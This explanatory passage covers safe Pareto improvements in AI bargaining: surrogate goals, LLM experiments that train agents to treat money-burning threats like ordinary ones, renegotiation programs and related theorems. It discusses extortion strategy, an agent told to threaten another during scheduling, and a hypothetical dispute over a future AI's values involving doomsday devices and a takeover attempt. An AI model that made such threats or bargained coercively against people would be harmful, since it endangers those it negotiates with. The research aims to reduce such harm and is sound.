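In the Demand Game, both parliaments had to change their commissions' instructions. A principal worried about threats may need to change only its own agent, by giving it a surrogate goal that the principal doesn't care about. Anyone who wants to extort a concession can then threaten that goal instead of the principal's real interests.

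The idea of surrogate goals predates the formal theory of safe Pareto improvements. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently had a similar idea.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and that Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice decides to care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She now acts on U + V, where U is her original preferences and V is her aversion to the sphere. Bob can therefore threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, because the sphere now seems as bad to her as death. But if she refuses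 and Bob carries out his threat, nobody dies. Most people cannot rewrite their own preferences like this, but developers may be able to do it for an AI agent.

### What the threatener gains

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of a rival who tells a business owner's AI agent that it will spend $100 on negative adverts unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner can instruct the agent to mind the rival burning $100 of its own money as much as the owner would mind $100 of negative adverts. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work and costs the rival the same if it fails, but burning the money doesn't harm the owner.

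Suppose the agent gives in with probability p, the owner's departure is worth G to the rival, and carrying out the threat costs the rival c. The rival's expected gain from making the threat is

p·G - (1 - p)·c

The formula does not include the harm to the owner, which matters to the rival only because it makes the agent more likely to give in. If a harmless threat has the same p and c, the rival has no reason to insist on a harmful one.

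Some invented numbers show how much depends on p. Let G be $300 and c be $100, and suppose the agent gives in to 60% of threats to run adverts. The rival then expects to gain $140 from such a threat. If leaving the market costs the owner $400 and the adverts would do $1,000 of damage, the owner expects to lose $640. What the surrogate goal achieves depends on how often the agent gives in to threats to burn $100:

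| Agent gives in to burning threats | Rival's expected gain from a burning threat | Threat the rival prefers | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | $100 | Adverts | $640 |
| 60% of the time | $140 | Either | $640 or $240 |
| 70% of the time | $180 | Burning | $280 |

If the agent yields to burning threats too rarely, the surrogate goal is useless, because the rival goes back to threatening adverts. If it yields too often, it still deflects this rival and leaves the owner much better off than before, but it can also attract threats from people who would otherwise have made none. For example, a competitor who would gain only $50 from the owner's departure expects to lose $10 by threatening adverts, so it leaves the owner alone. If the agent gives in to 70% of burning threats, the same competitor expects to gain $5 by making one.

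Baumann therefore argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats exactly as attractive as they were. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish people for adopting it. They would target what those people originally cared about, since nothing else could deter someone who has not yet adopted the new goal. A vow never to give in to threats carries the same risk, because it also leaves the threatener worse off.

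Paying potential threateners to stay away avoids that risk, but the principal must work out how much the threateners could otherwise extort. A surrogate goal requires no such estimate, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. The owner does not need to know whether p is 60% or 10%, as long as it is the same for both kinds of threat.

### Concession equivalence and the cost ratio

If the agent treats both threats the same, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The owner could give the rival a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of adverts. But some rivals may overlook or not understand the surrogate goal, and the agent would then handle their ordinary threats differently from how the owner wanted.

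In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk instead favors the harmless threat by making it slightly less damaging for the threatener to carry out. It defines a surrogate threat as a claim that the threatener will bring about some outcome unless the target concedes, where the outcome harms the threatener but not the target's original goal. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would be α times as damaging for the threatener to carry out. The agenda calls a policy simply "concession-equivalent" when α is a tiny amount above 1.

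With α = 1.25, for example, the owner's agent responds to a threat to burn $80 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on adverts. The rival's expected gain is 0.6 × 300 - 0.4 × 80 = $148, compared with $140 from threatening adverts. Carrying out the threat costs the rival less and does the owner no harm, and neither side has much reason to change its demands. The Center calls this an approximate SPI because the lower cost could lead the rival to demand very slightly more.

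The definition is about how the agent responds to threats, so the agent's broader preferences don't have to change. One way to produce the right responses is to give the agent a real dislike of burning money. Another is to give it a rule for responding to threats to burn money.

A larger cost ratio can also compensate a threatener for the risk that the policy is a sham, but only up to a point. Suppose the rival thinks that the agent follows the policy with probability r and otherwise ignores burning threats. With α = 1.25, the rival prefers to threaten burning only if 148r - 80(1 - r) is at least 140, which requires r to be above 96%. Even if the surrogate threat cost nothing to carry out, r would have to be at least 78%.

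### Why would a threatener believe it?

A threatener chooses its target according to what it believes the agent cares about, and that belief may be wrong. The owner might pretend that the agent has a surrogate goal, so that the rival makes burning threats, which the agent can safely ignore. If the rival sees through this, it goes back to threatening adverts. If the agent really has the goal but the rival thinks it is a trick, the rival also threatens adverts, and the agent responds as it would have without the goal, so the owner is no worse off.

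An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it could attract threats. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. Developers could also build the goal into an AI system from the start, and other AI systems might be able to check for it by accurately simulating that system.

Past behaviour is poor evidence of a surrogate goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that people usually infer what someone values from what they do. Alice's efforts to avoid death show that she wants to live, but she would do little to show that she wants to prevent platinum spheres, because a good surrogate goal takes nothing away from her other aims. She could waste some resources on preventing spheres to prove that she means it, or find another way to make her goals visible. AI developers may be able to do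 the latter if they can make a system's goals transparent to outsiders.

The surrogate goal must also last. Once Alice dreads the sphere, she has a reason to protect this surrogate goal with another one, or to get rid of her dread so that nobody can exploit it. Yudkowsky thought this instability ruined the idea. Baumann thinks Alice could fix it by committing to keep her new preferences, though he admits it isn't clear how.

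### What should the surrogate goal be?

A good surrogate goal concerns something so rare in ordinary life that the agent never acts on the goal except under threat, which is why Baumann's sphere has such a precise diameter. Alternatively, the goal could stay dormant until someone makes a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann considers difficult.

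A single action should not be able to threaten both the surrogate goal and the real one. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate goal for Alice, since a threat to kill her targets both. It also helps if the surrogate goal has no upper limit, so that someone who wants to make a bigger threat can threaten to burn more money or make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Matching the cost of the two threats is hard. Threatening to kill someone is illegal, while making a platinum sphere is not, and the price of platinum may change. Threateners also know things about their own costs that the target does not, such as the damage to their reputation and the reactions of third parties (Baumann, 2019, *Surrogate goals and private information*). Suppose the rival expects the $100 of negative adverts to bring it $30 of new business. The adverts then have a net cost of only $70, so the rival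 would rather run them than burn $80, and the surrogate goal fails even with a cost ratio of 1.25.

The owner can respond by raising the ratio further. A tiny concession to the threatener would be enough if there were no private information. When there is, as Baumann says, the owner faces a trade-off, because a higher ratio deflects more threats but weakens the owner's bargaining position.

Other people's goals complicate this further. Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere pressures only Alice, while a threat to kill her still pressures the whole family. If unrelated people all adopt the same surrogate goal, each may face threats meant for someone else. Baumann suggests matching similar original goals with similar surrogate goals, but this would require a lot of coordination.

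### Four ways to give a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what were, to their knowledge, the first experiments on surrogate goals, testing whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then reviewed each twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. In the default version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model must decide whether to give in.

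The researchers first had to adjust the models' default behaviour. Some models tended never to give in to threats, which makes concession equivalence trivial because they ignore burning threats too. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore told every model to act rationally on behalf of its user, giving in to highly effective threats and ignoring silly ones. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario and estimated p as the share of answers that gave in. In some runs, the model could write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). In others, it had to answer at once.

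The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat burning $1,000 exactly like spending $1,000 to harm its user. The prompt included labelled examples of surrogate threats, ordinary threats and harmless requests. It didn't include examples of correct decisions, because the right decision depends on how the model responds to ordinary threats by default. If a model gives in to an ordinary threat a quarter of the time, it should give in to the matching surrogate threat equally often, which is hard to convey in a few sample answers.

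The researchers' second method was to fine-tune GPT-3.5, training it further on sample answers from 69 scenarios and testing it on 32 others. In one variant, they took the model's own answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching burning threats. They were surprised at how well this worked, because those answers never mention burning money. They also tried answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, discarding some so that the rest gave in as often as GPT-3.5 does by default. GPT-3.5's own answers produced better results. In every variant, they also trained the model to keep its usual responses to ordinary threats and to refuse pointless threats.

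The third method was a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times, and it works in three steps:

1. The model reads the scenario and decides whether it contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If so, the model rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount.
3. The model decides how to respond to the rewritten scenario. If it found no burning threat in the first step, it responds to the original text.

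Each step runs in a separate context, so the model decides without a record of the previous steps. If the burning threat appeared in the same context, the model might refuse because that threat poses no danger to its user. With separate contexts, perfect detection and translation would guarantee that the model responds as it would to an ordinary threat.

The fourth method used the same scaffold, but the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the translation. They trained it on 71 pairs of threats and tested it on the other 30.

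### How closely did the responses match?

For each scenario, let p be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and q the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the average of (q - p)² over all scenarios. Squaring the difference prevents giving in too rarely in one scenario from cancelling out giving in too often in another.

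With only 20 answers per scenario, chance alone would inflate this measure. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the raw squared difference would still average 0.025, which corresponds to a shift of about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of this sampling noise. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can fall below zero when p and q are nearly equal. A true value of 0.001 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points.

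Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the scaffold came a close second, and the prompt was much worse. The order was the same for every language model tested. However, the scaffold result for GPT-3.5 is weak because the model often refused to translate threats, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should also leave the response to ordinary threats unchanged. The same squared measure showed almost no change with fine-tuning or the scaffold, where the estimates were negative, but the prompt also did poorly on this test. For pointless threats, the researchers compared how often the models gave in before and after the change, since giving in to such threats is always a mistake. Fine-tuned models and the scaffold generally did well, while the prompt's effect varied from model to model.

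### Side effects

An agent that hates the burning of money might try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat. To test for this, the researchers generated 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn for some other reason. In 266 of these, someone plans to burn the money on purpose, often as performance art, and in the other 950 the danger is accidental. The researchers measured how much each method changed the model's willingness to save the money. They converted the squared differences into approximate percentage points:

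| Method | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffold | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning, with the surrogate-goal prompt | About 9 points |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

They suspect that a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable for most purposes. The scaffold does best because the model receives the original text and responds as usual unless the scaffold detects a burning threat.

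Standard benchmarks gave similar results. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on general knowledge, mathematics or programming. The prompt did not affect GPT-4's scores, but it made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another test asked the models whether they agreed with statements on topics such as seeking power or deferring to experts. Their stated opinions hardly changed under any method, though the prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often. The comparison of opinions covers only 197 statements, the ones that every combination of model and method answered.

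The researchers favour the scaffold because it performs about as well as fine-tuning on threats and changes the agent's other behaviour less. A rival may also find it easier to trust. A rival who knows how the agent responds to ordinary threats would only have to check the detection and translation steps, whereas fine-tuning may have changed the model in ways that are harder to inspect.

### From fixed scenarios to live opponents

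The experiment shows that fairly simple methods could make language models treat two threats alike when the researchers wrote both threats. It does not test whether a surrogate goal deflects threats, because no opponent chose between spreading rumours and burning money, or had to decide whether to believe that the agent cared about the difference. The agent may also yield far too often in a few situations even if its average error is small, and a live opponent would have a strong incentive to look for those situations or to word its threat so that the detection step misses it.

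The choice between giving in and refusing is also much simpler than most negotiations. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a business owner could respond to negative adverts with a positive advertising campaign, but it is not clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat may also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat does not. In such cases, researchers would not know which responses to train for, so the paper proposes measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

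The tests also used old models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Newer models may be better at following a prompt about surrogate goals, but more capable models did not reliably do better in this experiment, as the contrast between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 shows. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that current models still reason poorly about SPIs in most cases, even when given plenty of background material. It plans to test models first in conversations and later in negotiations between agents.

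The closest test on 2026 models had one AI agent threaten another, but gave neither a surrogate goal. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one agent to use threats while scheduling a meeting with the other. The threatening agent often won its preferred slot, but 44.7% of the negotiations ended without a deal.

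## How can agents renegotiate a bargain that has failed?

A surrogate goal changes what a threatener can target, and it is set before bargaining starts. Renegotiation happens after bargaining has failed. Each agent bargains exactly as it would have anyway, but has an extra rule. If the bargaining ends badly and the other agent has a matching rule, the two replace the bad outcome with one that is better for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out when a principal would want its agent to have such a rule, and how much the principal could then count on getting.

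### Program games and subjective equilibrium

Their setting is a program game, which is built on an ordinary game, the base game, whose payoffs both players know. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action in the base game. The players submit their programs at the same time, and every program must finish running, whatever program it faces. The short program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is one such program. Outside software, DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could write climate bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

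Most earlier work on program games looked for program equilibria. That leaves out players who guess wrong about each other's programs, and wrong guesses are what cause a clash of demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium. Each player i has a probability distribution βᵢ over the programs that the other player j might submit, and chooses the program pᵢ that maximises

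E[Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ)], with pⱼ distributed according to βᵢ.

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff when the two programs run against each other. Since the players' beliefs may be wrong, a subjective equilibrium can be a very bad outcome for all of them. The concept is therefore poorly suited to predicting what players will do, but it is useful for testing a safeguard, because a result that holds for all beliefs of some broad kind is stronger than one that holds only when players predict each other correctly.

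The two AI assistants who had to arrange a meeting were playing what the paper calls the Scheduling Game. The payoffs depend on which slots the assistants name:

| What the assistants name | Payoff to principal 1 | Payoff to principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both name Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose principal 1 thinks that principal 2 has sent one of two programs. The stubborn program always names Slot 2. The flexible program names Slot 1 if it faces the program "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. If principal 1 sends a program that names Slot 2, it gets 1 for certain. If it sends "always Slot 1", it gets 3 from the flexible program and 0 from the stubborn one. Sending "always Slot 1" therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever principal 1 puts the chance of the flexible program above 1/3. If principal 2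 reasons the same way about Slot 2, both send stubborn programs, no meeting takes place, and both get 0.

### The renegotiation program, line by line

A renegotiation program has two parts. One is a default program, which is whatever the principal would otherwise have sent. The other is a renegotiation function, which takes any outcome of the base game and returns an outcome that is at least as good for both players. For at least one outcome, it must return something strictly better for somebody. When the program meets another program, it runs through these steps:

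1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against the other program and plays the resulting action.
2. If so, it works out the default outcome by running the two default programs against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to the default outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results are the same, it plays its own part in the new outcome.
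5. If they differ, it plays its own part in the default outcome.

Suppose the default programs are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", and both renegotiation functions turn every clash into a meeting at Slot 3 but leave agreed meetings unchanged. Each program detects that the other is a renegotiation program and computes the default outcome, which is a clash worth 0 to each side. Both programs therefore name Slot 3, and each principal gets 1. If principal 2's default program had been the flexible one, the default outcome would have been a meeting at Slot 1, and the principals would have kept their payoffs of 3 and 1.

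In the Demand Game, the safety of the new instructions depended on assuming that the commissions would play a relabelled game as they would have played the original. Renegotiation doesn't need this assumption, because the programs compute the default outcome and then replace it. But each agent must be able to read and run the other's default program.

Proposition 1 in the paper states that adding any renegotiation function to both players' programs, whatever those programs are, is a safe Pareto improvement. The proof follows directly from the definitions, because the outcome either stays the same or moves to one that is at least as good for both players.

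### Would a principal choose to send one?

Proposition 1 compares the case where both sides carry the rule with the case where neither does. A principal that has to decide alone may also worry that its willingness to accept a fallback will weaken its bargaining position.

Proposition 2 addresses this worry. In any subjective equilibrium where a player's program does not renegotiate, the player can replace it with a renegotiation program that keeps the original as its default and uses any renegotiation function. Under one assumption about beliefs, the result is still a subjective equilibrium, so the player loses nothing in expectation by switching.

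The proof shows that the new rule never leaves the player worse off, whichever program the other side sent. If that program does not renegotiate, the player's default program runs as before. If it renegotiates to a different outcome from the player's, both sides play their defaults. If it renegotiates to the same outcome, the player does at least as well as by default.

The argument works only if the other side treats a renegotiation program no worse than the default program alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. Whenever the two programs fail to renegotiate, the other side's program must respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would respond to that program's default. The player's own default must treat the other side in the same way. They defend this assumption by arguing that if a program doesn't change how it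 behaves towards its rival, the rival has no reason to behave differently in return. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

The assumption is more demanding than it looks. The flexible program in the Scheduling Game violates it, because that program gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". A renegotiation program with "always Slot 1" as its default is a different text, so the flexible program names Slot 2, and principal 1 gets 0 instead of 3. With the beliefs described above, principal 1 would rather send "always Slot 1" on its own. Proposition 2 applies here only if principal 1 believes that the flexible program also checks the default of a renegotiation program and gives way if it is "always Slot 1". Principal 2 has good reason to write the program that way, since principal 2 gets 1 by giving way and 0 from a clash, but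 a careless or suspicious principal might not.

### A new dispute over the remedy

Both principals can send renegotiation programs and still fail to meet. Principal 1's function might turn a clash into a meeting at Slot 1, since payoffs of 3 and 1 are better for both sides than 0 and 0, while Principal 2's function might turn the same clash into a meeting at Slot 2. The results differ, so both programs play their defaults and both principals get 0. The principals now disagree over renegotiation functions instead of slots, which is a case of the SPI selection problem.

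DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each side accept many outcomes instead of one. In conditional set-valued renegotiation (Algorithm 2 in their paper), each program responds to a bad default outcome by announcing a set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule called the selection function must pick an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

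Suppose the principals can also use lotteries over the slots, and principal 1 accepts any improvement that gives principal 2 at most 1. If principal 2 accepts any improvement that gives principal 1 at most 1, the best outcome they both accept is Slot 3. If principal 2 instead accepts every improvement, they can choose any improvement principal 1 accepts, and the best of these for both sides is Slot 1. Principal 1 can therefore hold out for its favourite slot and still gain something if principal 2 holds out for its own.

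The paper argues that players have no reason to care which selection function they use, even though some functions favour one side. If they would reach an outcome under one function, they can reach it under any other, provided all players shrink their sets to that single outcome. They do need to use the same function, much as they need to write their programs in the same language, but this is a coordination problem, not a bargaining problem. The argument is plausible as long as each player expects the others to adjust their sets in this way.

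The sets must also depend on the rival's program. For example, principal 1 may face either of two rivals. Against the first, its current set would lead to a 50% chance of meeting at Slot 3, worth 0.5 to each side. Against the second, its set would lead to a lottery with a 60% chance of Slot 1, a 20% chance of Slot 3 and a 20% chance of no meeting. That lottery is worth 2 to principal 1 and 0.8 to principal 2. Adding a guaranteed meeting at Slot 3 to the set would help against the first rival. Against the second, the selection function might then choose Slot 3, and principal 1 would get 1 instead of 2. A principal that had to announce the same set for every rival might therefore leave Slot 3 out. If the set can vary with the rival's program, principal 1 can add Slot 3 only against the first rival.

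### The Pareto meet minimum

How far should a principal be willing to go? DiGiovanni and colleagues use a benchmark that they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. For each player, find the lowest payoff that the player gets in any efficient outcome. The list of these payoffs is the Pareto meet minimum:

(min u₁(a), min u₂(a)), where a ranges over all efficient outcomes.

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Their payoffs run from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so each player's lowest payoff is 1 and the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). A meeting at Slot 3 also gives (1, 1), but it is inefficient, because moving to Slot 1 would give principal 1 another 2 without making principal 2 worse off. In the game of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash, the Pareto meet minimum is also (1, 1), because a driver who swerves while the other dares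 gets 1. In games like these, the Pareto meet minimum gives each player what they would get by giving in completely.

Theorem 3 is the paper's main result. If a subjective equilibrium gives any player less than its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum, the theorem guarantees another subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs. In this second equilibrium, each player sends an extended version of its program and gets at least its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum.

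The extension adds certain outcomes to the set that the program announces. Take the outcome that the program would otherwise have reached against a given rival. The program adds every outcome that meets two conditions:

- The rival gets exactly what it would have had, or its Pareto meet minimum payoff if that is higher.
- The program's own principal gets at least what it would have had, and at least its Pareto meet minimum payoff.

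The paper calls these outcomes the player's Pareto meet projection. In the Scheduling Game, the projections look like this:

| Payoffs without the extension | Principal 1 adds | Principal 2 adds | Shared outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | (1, 1) to (1, 3) | 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | (1, 1) to (1, 3) | 1, 1 |
| 2, 0.8 | (2, 1) to (3, 1) | (2, 1) to (2, 2) | 2, 1 |

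In the last row, the principals could reach the shared outcome by tossing a coin between Slot 1 and Slot 3. Principal 1 would still get 2, and principal 2 would get 1 instead of 0.8.

The proof shows that adding these outcomes never hurts a principal, whichever rival it meets. If the rival's set contains none of them, nothing changes. If the rival accepts some of them and the programs would otherwise have failed to agree, the result is now one of the added outcomes, all of which are at least as good for both sides as the default. If the programs would have agreed without the additions, the selection function now chooses from a larger set, and every addition is at least as good for both sides as the old agreement. The theorem requires that such additions never lead the selection function to an outcome that is worse for anyone. When both programs include the extension, their projections always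 share an outcome, so they can replace any result that leaves someone below the Pareto meet minimum.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions. The game must have a continuous range of outcomes, as it does when players can use lotteries, or the projection might be empty. Players must be certain that nobody will punish them for using set-valued renegotiation, and that if they add their projection, the rival will change its own set only by adding outcomes from that projection. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a shorter account of the same result, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton also require that all sides be able to trust each other's commitments completely and that they commit independently, so the theorem does not cover a player who treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar rival will choose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where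 all three worked, has since found in unpublished work that the core argument does not seem to need simultaneous commitments, but it has yet to check this precisely.

The theorem also depends on how players break ties. Principal 1 could add only Slot 1 to its set, which by the same reasoning can never hurt it. If principal 2 added only Slot 2, the sets would still not overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a player who expects the same payoff from a small set and a larger one will prefer the larger, because it allows more chances to agree. That is reasonable, and a player has a positive reason to add Slot 3 if it sees any chance that the rival will accept Slot 3 but not Slot 1. But the clashes in this theory come from players who are too sure of winning, and a player who is sure that the rival will accept Slot 1 expects no gain from adding Slot 3.

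Rabin had already shown that players who talk before a game are guaranteed at least the Pareto meet minimum if each knows the other's strategy, but not if they may be mistaken about each other. Renegotiation programs extend this guarantee to players who may be mistaken, but only if those players can make binding conditional commitments, which Rabin's players did not need.

The guarantee is valuable mainly when conflict is very destructive. Macé and colleagues give the example of Aliceland and Bobbesia dividing a territory worth 100. They can agree on any split, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with a payoff of -50. Before bargaining, each country names an outcome to replace the war. The replacement takes effect only if both name the same one. Each country also commits to bargain in the same way whether or not a replacement is in place. If the bargaining succeeds,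 the replacement makes no difference, and if it fails, both countries are better off. The Pareto meet minimum here is (0, 0), because a country that surrenders the whole territory gets 0. The guarantee therefore leaves each country at least 50 better off than war would, but it does not ensure that either gets any territory.

### Why the guarantee goes no higher

A coin toss between Slot 1 and Slot 2 would give each principal 2 on average, twice as much as Slot 3. But if principal 1's program accepted the coin toss as a fallback, principal 2 could gain by refusing Slot 1 to get the coin toss. Principal 1 would then lose its chance of getting 3. With Slot 3 as the fallback, principal 2 has no such incentive, because it gets 1 from either Slot 1 or Slot 3. The projection therefore never raises the rival's payoff above the Pareto meet minimum unless the rival would have had more anyway.

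DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating repeatedly from Slot 3 need not get the principals much further, even if every round is a strict improvement. Suppose principal 1 believes that in the last round principal 2 will probably accept an outcome worth 2.99 to principal 1 and 1.01 to principal 2. Principal 1's best plan is then to raise its offer in tiny steps and stop at 1.01. If principal 2 has the same belief about principal 1, both payoffs rise in every round, but neither ends above 1.01.

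Such beliefs exist for any number of rounds and any margin above the Pareto meet minimum, however small, in every bargaining game that meets some mild conditions. They also satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3. So no higher payoff is guaranteed unless the players' beliefs meet some further condition, though this does not mean that players will usually do so badly.

### Simulated wars

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives simulated conflict as a leading example of renegotiation. The parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if the bargaining fails, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This preserves the advantage of the stronger side, which might refuse to take part if the result were an equal split.

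Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, country A would win a war with a probability of 70%, and fighting would do 25 worth of damage to each side. On average, a real war is worth 45 to A and 5 to B, while a simulated war with the same odds is worth 70 to A and 30 to B. Both sides avoid the damage, and A still gets 40 more than B.

In the simplest version, the simulation is a lottery that gives A the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. Both sides must know that probability, and Macé and colleagues point out that A may accept only the lottery that reflects its military strength, while B accepts only an equal one. They would then fight, even though either lottery is better than war for both countries (the equal one is still worth 50 to A).

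Theorem 3 guarantees each player only its default payoff or its Pareto meet minimum payoff, whichever is higher. This does not help the two countries, because the Pareto meet minimum is again (0, 0) and both already expect more than that from a war. The guarantee improves on the default only when conflict would leave at least one side worse off than complete surrender. Nuclear war is the clearest case, because the guarantee rules out annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. In many ordinary wars, the guarantee would add nothing.

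Renegotiation can make a conflict less destructive without settling the dispute. In another of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a future AI system. Agent A demands a 50% share. Agent B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both programs propose that the agents attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Each agent makes the same demand whether or not the other is willing to renegotiate, a property called participation independence.

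The Center mentions two historical precedents. In single combat, two champions fought in place of their armies. In counting coup, a custom among the Plains peoples of North America, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy in battle and getting away. The Center acknowledges important differences. One is that an army whose champion had lost could still attack, whereas the theory assumes that programs carry out whatever they have agreed. Another is that a duel tests the champions and not the armies, so the side with the stronger army had a reason to refuse. A faithful simulation would remove that reason.

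A faithful simulation would also need accurate information about each side's forces, and each side may want to hide its weaknesses or its best weapons. This problem doesn't arise in the theorems because they assume that everyone knows all the payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues think the results could be made more general with programs that reveal private information only under agreed conditions, but they leave this for later work.

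### The flaw in Algorithm 2

Theorem 3 requires players to be certain that a rival will not bargain harder against a program with the extension. The researcher Lukas Finnveden noticed that Algorithm 2 gives the rival a reason to bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains in its 2026 agenda that the extended program offers a fallback to any rival that uses set-valued renegotiation, however aggressively it bargains. The rival therefore has little to lose by becoming more aggressive.

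The Scheduling Game shows how this could happen. Suppose that, without the extension, principal 1's program accepts only Slot 1 after a clash. Principal 2 then gets 1 if its program also accepts Slot 1 and 0 if it refuses, so principal 2 has a reason to accept. With the extension, principal 1's program will settle for Slot 3 if the other program refuses Slot 1. Principal 2 now gets 1 whether its program accepts or refuses, and a rule of refusing may earn it more against other opponents that give way. If principal 2's program refuses, principal 1's payoff falls from 3 to 1. If principal 1 foresees this, it may prefer to leave the extension out, and the guarantee then fails.

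The proposed repair is to make the fallback conditional. Principal 1's program would accept Slot 3 only if the rival bargains no harder than it would have against the same program without the extension. A rival that refuses Slot 1 because it expects the fallback would then get 0, while one that would have refused Slot 1 anyway would still get Slot 3. The Center thinks this change is straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works. The repair also demands more of the agents, because each must verify what its rival would have done against a program that nobody submitted, as well as what the rival does against the real one.

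The flaw does not affect Proposition 1, which only compares outcomes with and without renegotiation on both sides. Two programs that both carry the extension also still reach at least the Pareto meet minimum against each other. But the paper lacks a sound argument that each principal, deciding alone, would want its agent to carry the extension.

Macé and colleagues originally described the necessary assumptions about beliefs as mild. On 4 July 2026 they changed this to "arguably strong" and toned down other statements about how plausible the assumptions are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists new conceptual work on safe Pareto improvements but no corrected version of the theorem, and it attributes the slow progress to having very few people working on the subject.

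## Which promises make an improvement possible, and how often does one exist?

Renegotiation requires each side to read and run the other's program. Changed instructions require each side to see that the other's agent is pursuing the invented payoffs. Few principals could check either, especially when the decision-maker is a cabinet or a company board. In their AAAI 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study promises that are ex post verifiable, meaning that anyone who watches the game can tell whether a player has kept them. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce such promises. The principals don't need agents, because they can play the modified game themselves.

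### Giving up an action

The simplest promise of this kind is disarmament, in which a player publicly rules out some of its own actions. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, Alice, a contract lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob. Each makes a low, medium or high demand, and both do poorly if their combined demands are too high. Alice can also put loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the harm from loopholes but is less useful.

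For Alice, adding loopholes strictly dominates leaving them out, so Bob expects them and insists on a simple contract. Suppose Alice promises all their friends that she won't use loopholes, and would be too embarrassed to break her word. Bob can then accept a complicated contract, and both get exactly 1 more for every pair of demands. If both make medium demands, for example, each gets 5 instead of 4. Because every payoff rises by the same amount, the game over demands has the same structure, so under the isomorphism assumption they make the same demands as they would have without the promise.

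The example has a small gap, because under the paper's payoffs Bob is indifferent between simple and complicated contracts once the loopholes are gone. If he still insists on a simple one, Alice gets 1 less than she would have by default. Her promise is safe for her only if Bob gains at least slightly from a complicated contract.

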